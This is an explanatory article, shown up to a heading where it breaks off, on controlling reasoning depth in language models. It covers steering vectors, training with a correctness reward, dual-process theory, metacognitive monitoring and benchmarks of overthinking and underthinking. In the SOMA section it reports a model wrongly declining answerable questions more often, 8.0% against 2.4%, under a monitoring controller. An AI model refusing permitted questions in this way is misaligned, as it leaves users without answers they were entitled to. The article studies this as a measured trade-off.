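# Controlling the depth and stages of deliberation in language model reasoning

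## What can be controlled in a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything written so far. Its output is laid out differently, however. For example, DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes a marker that opens a thinking block, reasons in more or less ordinary prose, writes a second marker that closes the block, and then gives the user its answer. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, and researchers count its length in thinking tokens.

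In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. It solved 61.8% of them and wrote an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. Length followed difficulty to some degree, with fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, but the researchers still saw excessive reasoning on easy questions. GPT-4o, which goes more or less straight to a solution, solved 24.7% of the problems with an average of 711 tokens. Controlling a model's deliberation means changing how much reasoning text it writes and what that text does.

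### Why longer reasoning can help, and what it costs

Comparing two modes of one model, with the same weights, is cleaner than comparing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, because those models differ in far more than output length. A few tokens in the prompt switch Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, between thinking and non-thinking modes. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran both modes on 90 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Thinking raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.74 and the average response length from 2,700 tokens to at least 16,000.

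One explanation for why written steps help is that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, sends each token through a fixed stack of layers. It can therefore do only so many computations in sequence before it must output something. Once it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input to another pass through the layers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that the number of layers bounds the number of serial computations without written steps, and that T written steps raise the bound to T. Their theorems concern what an idealised transformer can compute, and training may not find those solutions.

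If the account is right, written steps should help most where each step needs the result of the one before. Kurtulush (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, running models without a thinking block once with room for only a very short answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens of working. The extra working did not always help. It raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on school arithmetic problems from 23.1% to 91.1%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 90.5% both ways, though it may have seen some of those questions in training. On short Python tasks, written steps lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 74.4% to 45.7% but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.2% to 85.4%.

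Every thinking token requires another pass through all the layers, which adds delay and expense whether or not it changes the answer. On AIME, thinking makes Qwen3-8B use roughly six times as many tokens. Some of those tokens are unnecessary, a problem researchers call overthinking. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a training study from January 2026, shortened the responses of Qwen3-8B by 28% and those of Qwen3-32B by 40%, with a loss of at most 2.5 points of accuracy.

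### Length, terseness and the kind of step

*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes a trace as a sequence of reasoning units followed by an answer. In these terms, "thinking less" can mean three things, which carry different risks. Suppose a trace has 20 steps of 50 tokens each, or 1,000 tokens in total. A limit of 500 tokens stops it after step ten, perhaps before the solution is in reach. Shortening each step to 25 tokens also brings the total to 500 but keeps all 20 steps. If ten of the steps only recheck earlier work, dropping them also saves 500 tokens and leaves the derivation whole, but it removes the chance to catch a mistake.

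A model's reasoning can vary in how long it is, how terse or careful each step is, and what kind of step comes next. For most purposes, steps can be roughly divided into execution steps, which carry the solution forward; reflection steps, which check earlier work; and transition steps, which switch to another approach. "Fast" and "slow" thinking, labels borrowed from dual-process theory in psychology, describe whole styles of trace in which all three variables usually change together.

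*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) divides reasoning more finely, using GPT-4o to label sentences in model responses with categories such as deduction, recalled knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. Across 100 tasks, five reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response and five ordinary models averaged 14.4. Deduction made up a similar share of the text in both groups, but backtracking and uncertainty made up a larger share in the reasoning models' responses.

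All of this concerns a single reasoning trace. Using more computation when a model answers is usually called "test-time scaling", and the term also covers methods that sample many complete answers and take a vote, or that search over partial solutions. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, treat these approaches separately because they fail in different ways. A model with only one trace can recover from an early misconception only by revising its own work, which is a reason to be careful about suppressing reflection.

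There are three places to act:

- On the text, a controller can set a token limit, close the thinking block early, or append a word such as "Wait" so that the reasoning goes on.
- On the activations, it can change the numbers inside the network while the network runs, leaving the weights and the prompt alone.
- On the training, developers can change the weights themselves, so that the model writes shorter or different traces without any outside help.

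### Activations and the residual stream

Acting on text needs little further explanation. Acting on activations does. At each token, each layer of the model computes a vector, a list of numbers that runs into the thousands in most of these models. That vector is the activation. Layers do not replace the vector they receive; they add to it. In simplified form, a layer that receives h does the following:

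h ← h + attention(h)

h ← h + feedforward(h)

In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, Qwen3-8B has 36 and Qwen-2.5-32B has 64. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a researcher can add a vector to it too, and every later layer will receive that vector as part of its input.

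### The difference-of-means steering vector

What to add? The commonest recipe is to collect examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, average the activations of each group at some layer, and subtract:

v = average(with the behaviour) − average(without it)

The result, v, is a steering vector. *VERS* (2026) traces the idea from ActAdd, an early version that took the difference between a single pair of prompts, to contrastive activation addition, which averaged the difference over many pairs.

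Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two tokens from checking steps have the activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average to (5, 4). Two tokens from plain derivation have (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (2, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (5, 4) − (2, 3) = (3, 1). The model then reaches a new token with activation (5, 5). Adding half the vector gives (6.5, 5.5), which should make the model more likely to check its work. Subtracting half gives (3.5, 4.5), which should make checking less likely. A third option is to remove the direction. The activation contains (5×3 + 5×1) / (3² + 1²) = 2 copies of the vector, so removal gives (5, 5) − 2×(3, 1) = (−1, 3), which has no component along (3, 1).

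A vector computed this way can capture more than checking. With the same made-up numbers, suppose the first rises with checking, while the second rises only with the token's position in the trace. Checks tend to come late, so the vector includes position as well as checking, and steering shifts both. *Reflection Steering* (2026) warns that reflective and non-reflective states in real models also differ in content, position and trace length, so suppressing their plain mean difference may weaken useful reasoning too.

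Applying this method in practice involves several choices that the toy example leaves out. Venhoff and colleagues generated traces for 500 tasks and averaged activations over the tokens that GPT-4o had labelled with a behaviour, plus the token just before, where the shift to that behaviour begins. They compared this average with the average over the whole dataset. They then rescaled each vector to the typical size of an activation and picked the layer where they estimated that the vector most affected the next token. For backtracking, that was layer 12 in an 8-billion-parameter model and layer 29 in a 14-billion-parameter one. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector raised the share of tokens in backtracking passages, and subtracting it lowered that share. This is good evidence that the vector controls the behaviour, as far as GPT-4o's imperfect labels can be trusted, but it doesn't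 show whether the answers stay correct.

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy while steering Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode. They averaged the model's activations over its thinking-mode responses, subtracted the average over its non-thinking responses, and added multiples of the difference at layer 18. Positive multiples push the model towards thinking.

| Strength | Accuracy on AIME | Tokens per response | Reflection words per response |
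|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 2,800 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 3,600 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 6,200 | 12.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 9,200 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 15,800 | 81.2 |

Adding one vector closes most of the gap to the real thinking mode. But the experiment used only one response to each of 90 problems, so the accuracies could easily be off by several points, and with the vector at full strength, 24% of responses reached the 32,768-token limit. Length and the use of reflection words (such as "wait" and "hmm") also rise together, so the experiment can't establish which of them is responsible for the gain.

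Steering is also useful only up to a certain strength. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) shortened reasoning traces by pushing activations towards a direction linked to the end of reasoning, and lengthened them by pushing away from it. Accuracy changed by only about 1% at strengths up to 0.4. Beyond about 0.8, the model started to loop, so the extra length was no longer meaningful computation. These values do not apply across papers, and *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a strength of −100 on a vector rescaled to length one.

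### Training with a reward for correct answers

Reinforcement learning made the traces long. The model writes several responses to a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens of the better responses more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues give the scores for groups of five, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If only one response is correct, it scores +1.79 and the others −0.45 each, but if four are correct, each of them scores only +0.45. Rare successes on hard questions therefore count most. DeepSeek trained a forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in this way, with one reward for correctness and another for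 using the thinking block properly. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its responses grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward doesn't depend on length, so a right answer receives the same reward after 500 tokens as after 15,000. The obvious change is to add a length penalty, a deduction that grows with the number of thinking tokens.

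### The tests and the models

A handful of tests recur in this research:

- GSM8K has school-level arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps.
- MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has two papers of 15 problems a year, each with a number as its answer.
- GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.
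- LiveCodeBench has programming problems of the kind set in algorithm contests.

Some math benchmarks are more informative than others. DeepSeek-R1 already scored 97.3% on MATH-500 in early 2025, so shortening a strong model's reasoning traces on that benchmark without losing accuracy may only show that the problems were easy for the model. AIME is harder, but each year's set has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, as much as some of the effects that papers report.

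Most steering studies use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because steering requires reading and changing activations, and a company's chat service or API normally returns only text. *Beyond the Opening* (2026), a study of how a trace's first token affects its length, uses models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses models of 8 to 32 billion. Many of these are distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training existing small models on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, without applying reinforcement learning to the small models. Venhoff and colleagues, who worked only with distilled models, leave open whether their results hold for models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

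## How far the psychology of fast and slow thinking fits language models

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thought into a quick, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind. How well this division fits language models determines whether a controller needs to choose between two distinct modes of reasoning or set how long a single process runs.

### Two kinds of thinking in people

In 1974, the psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans showed people cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which cards they would turn over to test a rule. When the rule was that a card with a B never has a 3 on its back, people tended to choose the B and the 3, which was correct, and to explain correctly that these cards could prove the rule false. When the rule was that a card with a B always has a 3 on its back, people tended to choose the same two cards with a different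 justification, although the 3 cannot disprove this rule. Wason and Evans suspected that people were simply picking the cards named in the rule, and that a second process then supplied the reasons.

Steven Sloman's *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (1996) distinguished associative thinking from rule-based thinking, partly because people can feel drawn to two contradictory answers at once. Keith Stanovich and Richard West named the two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2 in 2000, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the names famous. According to Kahneman, System 1 produces answers automatically, and System 2, which takes effort, accepts most of them with little checking.

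The best-known illustration comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. The item is useful because a random slip in arithmetic would rarely produce exactly 10 cents.

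Textbook versions of the theory describe System 1 as fast, automatic, unconscious and prone to bias, and System 2 as the opposite on every count. Critics object that these features do not reliably occur together. A chess master can find a sound move at a glance, and people can use slow, conscious reasoning to defend a mistake. Evans and Stanovich responded in 2013 with a narrower definition, in which slow thinking depends on working memory and fast thinking does not. They treated the other features as common but not defining. This preserves the distinction, but the speed of an answer no longer shows which kind of thinking produced it.

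Other critics doubt that there are two kinds of thinking, because a single process that runs for longer or draws on more information could explain the same results. William Cunningham and Philip Zelazo proposed in 2007 that the same neural network produces both quick and considered judgements, which differ only in the time or reflection spent on them. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues apply this idea to language models, treating intuition as a short chain of thought and deliberation as a long one.

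Wim De Neys has revised the theory to explain how people know when to start deliberating. Older versions had trouble with this because noticing that an intuition is wrong seems to require deliberation in the first place. De Neys found that people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem are often less confident than when they answer a version without the trap. Some people also give the right answer straight away, under time pressure. In his account, the correct and incorrect answers can both arise as intuitions. If one is much stronger, the person gives that answer. If they are close in strength, the uncertainty triggers deliberation, which continues until the uncertainty falls.

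### Reflection tests with and without written reasoning

Writers on language models apply the labels System 1 and System 2 differently. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) puts ordinary models under System 1 and reasoning models under System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for practitioners, puts every model that writes token by token, including ordinary chat models, under System 2 and keeps System 1 for models that return a decision in one step.

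Some evidence supports the survey's mapping. A single set of weights can produce both short, direct derivations and long traces full of checks, as Qwen3-8B's two modes show, and Lin and colleagues found two such styles when they set out to steer between them. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 new reflection test items to ten OpenAI models and 455 people. In one item, printed in the preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer is that the camera costs 40 cents, when it actually costs 20.

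| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

When told to use algebra, GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote out its working every time, and its intuitive errors fell by 51 percentage points, as the mapping predicts. Accuracy rose by less than half as much, because the model often made other mistakes in the algebra. ChatGPT-4 is harder to fit to the mapping because it solved most of the items without written working. GPT-3-davinci-003 also improved without written working. After 30 solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy on bat-and-ball items rose from 0% to 78%. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to a well-developed intuition. But the examples make the task much easier, because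 every item of that type can be solved by subtracting the stated difference from the total and halving the result.

These models are now outdated, and the test more or less is too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the classic bias errors. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) found that some current models still give intuitive wrong answers when told to play the part of people with a stated level of reflection, and that they do so more often when they think first. Across 1,200 answers per setting, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the intuitive error 17.3% of the time with thinking on and 2.3% with it off. DeepSeek V4-Pro's rates were 12.7% and 1.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost never made the error in either setting.

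If intuitive errors were a mark of fast processing, thinking should have made them rarer. Perhaps the models used the trace to work out what an unreflective person would say, although the experiment did not test this. The experiment is a poor replication of the earlier study because the models were role-playing, but it shows that a long trace can lead to the "intuitive" answer when the instructions call for it.

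Correct answers are not reliable signs of slow thinking either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo3-32B, an open model, through its initial training. At each saved stage, they compared the probabilities of the correct and the intuitive answer on 200 variants of each reflection problem. The model swung back and forth between favouring the correct answer and favouring the intuitive one. It wrote no reasoning, so written deliberation could not have caused the swings.

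Models may also recall an answer, or a type of answer, without solving the problem. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models did worse on trick-free questions phrased like riddles than on genuine riddles. In about half of the trick-free trials, they looked for an inventive solution although the plain reading was correct. Models' errors may also differ from people's. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) found that most wrong answers did not match human biases. Those that did made up at most 21.7% of any model's responses.

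Written reasoning can still help when intuition misleads, but the benefit is smaller. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), models predicted the effects of policies. Reasoning in writing multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 17.3, but by only 4.8 when the true result was counter-intuitive. This may be because the trace starts from the same mistaken expectation and later steps only partly correct it.

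### More of the same computation

The simplest objection to applying the psychology of fast and slow thinking to language models is that a model runs every token through the same layers, whether it is giving a one-word answer or checking a proof. "Slow" thinking may therefore just mean generating more tokens.

Neurons, too, presumably work in much the same way whether a person guesses or calculates, so this point is less decisive than it looks. Evans and Stanovich define deliberation by its dependence on working memory, and a model's written trace can play a similar part by holding intermediate results. Psychologists test for this dependence by having people rehearse digits while they reason, which disrupts deliberation more than intuition. The nearest equivalent for a model is to forbid the written steps. Doing so lowered ChatGPT-4's score on the reflection items by only seven points, whereas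 Qwen3-8B loses more than three-quarters of its accuracy on AIME without its thinking mode. The written steps therefore seem to matter for hard mathematics, but many reflection items don't require them.

If thinking tokens measure something like effort, models should write most on the problems that take people longest. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found this correlation on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, after controlling for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested for the same correlation on 50 made-up words and found it in only some comparisons, mainly those with OpenAI's o4-mini. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two GPT-OSS models and found that changing their reasoning budget did not change how closely their effort tracked human effort. Such a correlation is also weak evidence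 about mechanism, because a problem with more steps takes longer on almost any account of reasoning.

Steering gives the continuum view more direct support. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, length and accuracy rose together with each increase in steering strength, with no sudden jump between modes. But these are averages over many responses. They could rise just as smoothly if, at a middle setting, half the responses were short and direct and half were long and full of checks. Distinguishing a continuum from a mix of two modes would require checking whether individual responses cluster around two lengths or spread out between them.

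### Training a model towards each style

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained models towards either fast or slow thinking and compared them across tasks. They assembled 2,000 questions about everyday judgement, such as whether a fasting diet is effective, each with a confident fast answer based on a mental shortcut and a more careful, analytical slow answer. GPT-4o wrote most of these from an expert's examples, and the expert revised about a fifth of them. The slow answers were much longer at first, so the researchers had GPT-4o even up the lengths, to about 82 tokens for fast answers and 84 for slow ones. They then trained one model with the fast answers preferred and another with the slow answers preferred, using preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely and its rival less likely.

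The results below are accuracies for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under direct preference optimisation, one of the two training methods.

| Test | Original model | Trained towards fast | Trained towards slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 71.4% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
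| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |

Slow training clearly helped on two of the arithmetic tests. The matching claim, that fast training suits common sense, is based on gains of 1.4 and 0.7 points, which are small enough that they could plausibly be due to chance. The slow model's large loss on StrategyQA nearly disappeared with the second training method, which gave it a score of 67.4%.

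Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on blends of the two kinds of answer, and accuracy changed steadily as the blend shifted from one kind to the other. This again fits a continuum, with the same reservation about averages. The fast and slow training examples were equally long, and none was a mathematical derivation. The slow models gave more hedged answers and assigned lower probabilities to the tokens they wrote, while the fast models gave definite answers sooner on common-sense questions. "Fast" in this experiment therefore refers mostly to confidence and style, which a controller that only counts tokens would not detect.

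### Monitoring and control as separate jobs

Research on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, instead separates monitoring from control, a distinction Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens made in 1990. Monitoring means assessing how the thinking is going, for example through a feeling that an answer is right. Control means acting on that assessment by continuing, changing course or stopping. Valerie Thompson and colleagues found in 2011 that people spent longer rethinking a first answer when their feeling of rightness about it was weaker. Monitoring and control can fail separately, since a person may miss a mistake, or notice it and carry on anyway.

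*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a monitoring signal inside models, scoring conflict as high when two competing answers were about equally strong. Models told to prioritise the user adopted an outside suggestion in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. Under another instruction, adoption fell from 11% to 7% as conflict rose. The signal may therefore help regulate behaviour, but the correlation could also arise because harder questions produce both the conflict and the change in behaviour.

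Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, gave the monitoring to a second model. Their reasoning model pauses about every 256 thinking tokens, and a fast model called Jev estimates the probability, p, that a statement about the trace is true. For overthinking, the statement is roughly that the trace has reached a final answer and keeps rechecking it without naming a specific doubt. A controller then updates a running score:

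S ← max(0, S + log(p / (1 − p)))

A probability of 0.7 adds 0.85 to the score and 0.3 subtracts the same amount, so later low readings soon cancel one mistaken alarm. When the score first rises above zero, the controller inserts a reminder into the trace to consider whether the recent checks are useful, and resets the score. If the score then reaches a threshold, the controller ends the thinking and has the model answer. With the threshold of 1.5 used for an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, two readings of 0.7 after the reminder are enough to end the thinking.

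The system cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 36% and the distilled model's by 16%, and average accuracy rose slightly for both. Results on individual tests were mixed. Qwen3-8B solved four more of the 60 AIME problems but lost 1.4 points on MATH-500. The results were more telling on questions with missing or contradictory information, which Qwen3-8B declined to answer 70.5% of the time on its own and 87.2% with the system. However, the system also raised the share of answerable questions it wrongly declined from 2.4% to 8.0%. In a smaller test, reminders alone raised the rate of correctly declined questions only from 72% to 74%, while adding the takeover raised it to 92%. In one trace, the model identified the missing term at once but still wrote 6,148 tokens and answered under an assumption.

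### Where a controller should act

If language models have two distinct kinds of thinking, a controller would naturally choose between them at the start of the trace, setting one mode for the whole problem. It would have to estimate the problem's difficulty before the model has written anything, and settings between the two modes should produce a mixture of them. If deliberation instead varies along a continuum, the controller can act anywhere in the trace, through a token limit or a steering strength, and the main problem is choosing how much deliberation to use.

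De Neys's account instead suggests deliberating at particular moments. Leibo and colleagues suggest how this might apply to language models. The bat-and-ball problem can make both "10 cents" and the start of the equation likely continuations, and in their view a long chain of thought is a learned habit for settling between them. A controller would then extend reasoning where different answers have similar probabilities and stop once one is much more likely than the others. It would have to compare whole answers, though, because the next token can also be uncertain when the model could word the same thought in several ways.

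On the metacognitive view, the right intervention depends on whether the model fails to detect its mistakes or fails to act on them. In the first case, more checking steps or a separate monitor could help. In the second, as when Qwen3-8B detected the missing term but carried on, extra checking would only lengthen the trace, and the controller has to make the model change its approach after it detects a mistake.

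## Measuring over-long reasoning on simple problems

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) contains the best-known example of overthinking. When asked what 2 plus 3 is, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 901 tokens containing 13 solutions, one of them in binary, although the first solution had reached 5 after 39 tokens. On average, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models. Most later attempts to measure overthinking build on this study or dispute its findings.

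### Outcome and process efficiency

Chen and colleagues treat each part of a response that states an answer as one solution. Their first measure is the share of tokens that a model spends up to and including its first correct solution:

outcome efficiency = average over questions of (tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens)

A question scores zero only if none of the solutions is correct. A model still gets credit if it finds the right answer and then switches to a wrong one, so the measure does not distinguish this harmful overthinking from verbose overthinking, which keeps the right answer.

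The second measure ignores correctness and asks how much of the response tries something new:

process efficiency = average over questions of (tokens in solutions with a new approach / all tokens)

Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80, which is 12, and writes this invented trace of 1,000 tokens.

| Solution | Approach | Answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply 80 by 0.15 | 14 | 200 |
| 2 | Multiply 80 by 0.15 again | 12 | 150 |
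| 3 | Add 10% of 80 and 5% of 80 | 12 | 250 |
| 4 | Add 10% of 80 and 5% of 80 again | 12 | 400 |

The model first reaches 12 after 350 tokens, so outcome efficiency is 350 / 1,000 = 35%. Solutions 1 and 3 introduce new approaches, so process efficiency is (200 + 250) / 1,000 = 45%. Solution 2 corrects the mistake but adds nothing to process efficiency, so a low score doesn't mean the repetition was useless. For QwQ's answer to 2 plus 3, outcome efficiency is 4.3% and process efficiency is 35.8%.

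On the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500, outcome efficiency was below 50% for both QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. Both models wrote more solutions per problem on the two easiest levels than on the two hardest (4.6 versus 3.9 for DeepSeek-R1), even though their responses were longer on harder problems. When a response contained a correct solution, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time.

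Everything after the first correct answer can be called waste only in hindsight, because the model has no answer key while it reasons. When Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on responses that ended at the first correct answer, its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When the responses kept one more correct solution, accuracy was 92.8%. Ending at the first correct answer thus lost only nine or ten problems, but a loss is what one would expect if some checking is worth the extra tokens.

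Still, most of the excess on this benchmark seems harmless. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compared four groups of benchmarks across six open models. The MATH problems had the largest share of redundant tokens, 78.8%, and the smallest loss of accuracy from overthinking, 1.83 points.

### Distance from the shortest correct trace

Another approach compares the length of a model's responses with that of the shortest known correct response. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's average response length on a question and subtracts the length of the shortest correct response from any model tested. The average of this difference over all questions is the global overthinking score. A local score uses one model alone, subtracting the length of its shortest response from that of its longest.

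Suppose a model answers the same question three times, in 900, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens, for an average of 1,800. If another model got the question right in 400 tokens, the first model's global excess is 1,800 − 400 = 1,400 tokens. Its local excess is the difference between its own longest and shortest answers, 3,000 − 900 = 2,100 tokens. In tests, QwQ-32B had a global excess of 11,248 tokens, while Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary model, had 161.

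The baseline is unreliable, though. Some of the questions came from GPQA, which is multiple-choice, so the shortest correct response may be a lucky guess. The more responses researchers sample, the shorter the minimum is likely to be. The score also leaves out accuracy, which matters for judging Pu and colleagues' remedy, ThoughtTerminator. It sets a token limit based on the question's predicted difficulty, repeatedly reminds the model how many tokens remain, and forces an answer when they run out. ThoughtTerminator cut QwQ-32B's global score by 91%, but accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. The accuracy of a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 50% to 80%.

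Pu and colleagues also wrote DUMB500, a set of 500 very easy questions. Models that wrote more were no more accurate on its maths questions and did worse on its chat, coding and everyday-task questions. However, the grading criteria for chat and everyday tasks included conciseness, so part of that result follows from how the answers were graded.

### OptimalThinkingBench and underthinking

A model that hardly thinks at all would score well if we measured only wasted reasoning. The opposite failure is underthinking, which means stopping or dropping a line of thought too early. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from shortest-path puzzles, where models without a thinking mode named a systematic search method but then took the first plausible route without checking it.

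Their benchmark tests for both failures. The simple half has 1,327 general questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod, and 133 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH. Llama-4-Maverick, an ordinary model, wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept those on which eight out of eight further attempts by the same model gave the expected answer. They define the score as the area under a curve of accuracy against token limit, which for each correct answer comes to:

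credit = 1 − (thinking tokens / 1,000), with a minimum of zero

A correct answer scores 0.8 after 200 thinking tokens and 0 after 1,000 or more. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length.

The hard half has 550 reasoning puzzles of 11 kinds and 60 competition maths problems, scored by accuracy with no deduction for length. To choose the tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues looked for ones where the tiny Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat the huge Qwen3-235B without it by more than ten points. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the simple score S and the hard score H:

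combined score = 2 × S × H / (S + H)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't make up for one failure by avoiding the other.

| Model | Thinking tokens on simple questions | Accuracy on simple questions | Simple score | Hard score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 97.5% | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 97.1% | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
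| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 99.3% | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not thinking | 0 | 97.4% | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1,632 | 98.3% | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 0 | 96.9% | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

None of the 33 models did well on both halves, though OpenAI's o3 came closest. Qwen3-235B is more accurate on both halves when it thinks, but its combined score is lower. That result depends heavily on the 1,000-token cut-off. A correct answer after 1,600 tokens scores 0, but it would score 0.84 with a 10,000-token cut-off. So the ranking partly reflects a judgement about how much delay users should accept. Aggarwal and colleagues also guaranteed some of the contrast by picking hard tasks on which a large model did badly without thinking.

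The two halves are most useful for testing remedies. Aggarwal and colleagues tried six pairings of a model with a method for shortening its reasoning. All six reduced token use on the simple questions, but five lowered accuracy on the hard ones, by up to 13 points. All 33 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores can't show how well the leading models of 2026 match effort to difficulty.

### Simple for which model?

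One model may need several steps to answer a question that another can answer immediately. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, including the Qwen3 family from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, on tasks the researchers considered simple. On simple reasoning tasks, thinking mainly helped models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the task was to recall or look up facts, thinking made little difference at any model size.

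Zhang and colleagues' more detailed results show that the benefit of thinking varies widely between tasks. For Qwen3-235B, thinking raised accuracy on first-grade word problems only slightly, from 97.4% to 100%. On GSM8K, which they also count as simple, it raised accuracy from 74.8% to 91.5%. On the hardest of five levels of date arithmetic, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 45.4%. This fivefold increase is hard to reconcile with their argument that reasoning beyond a model's capacity is pure overthinking.

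Newer models can do more without written reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash got 96.0% of four-digit multiplications right without written working. GPT-5.2 got 33.2% right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, although selection effects may have influenced the two GPT figures. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises similar work by Wu and colleagues, who found that the best length for a chain of thought shrinks as models become more capable. A fixed set of "hard" questions will therefore gradually become a test of overthinking.

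### The Apple puzzle dispute

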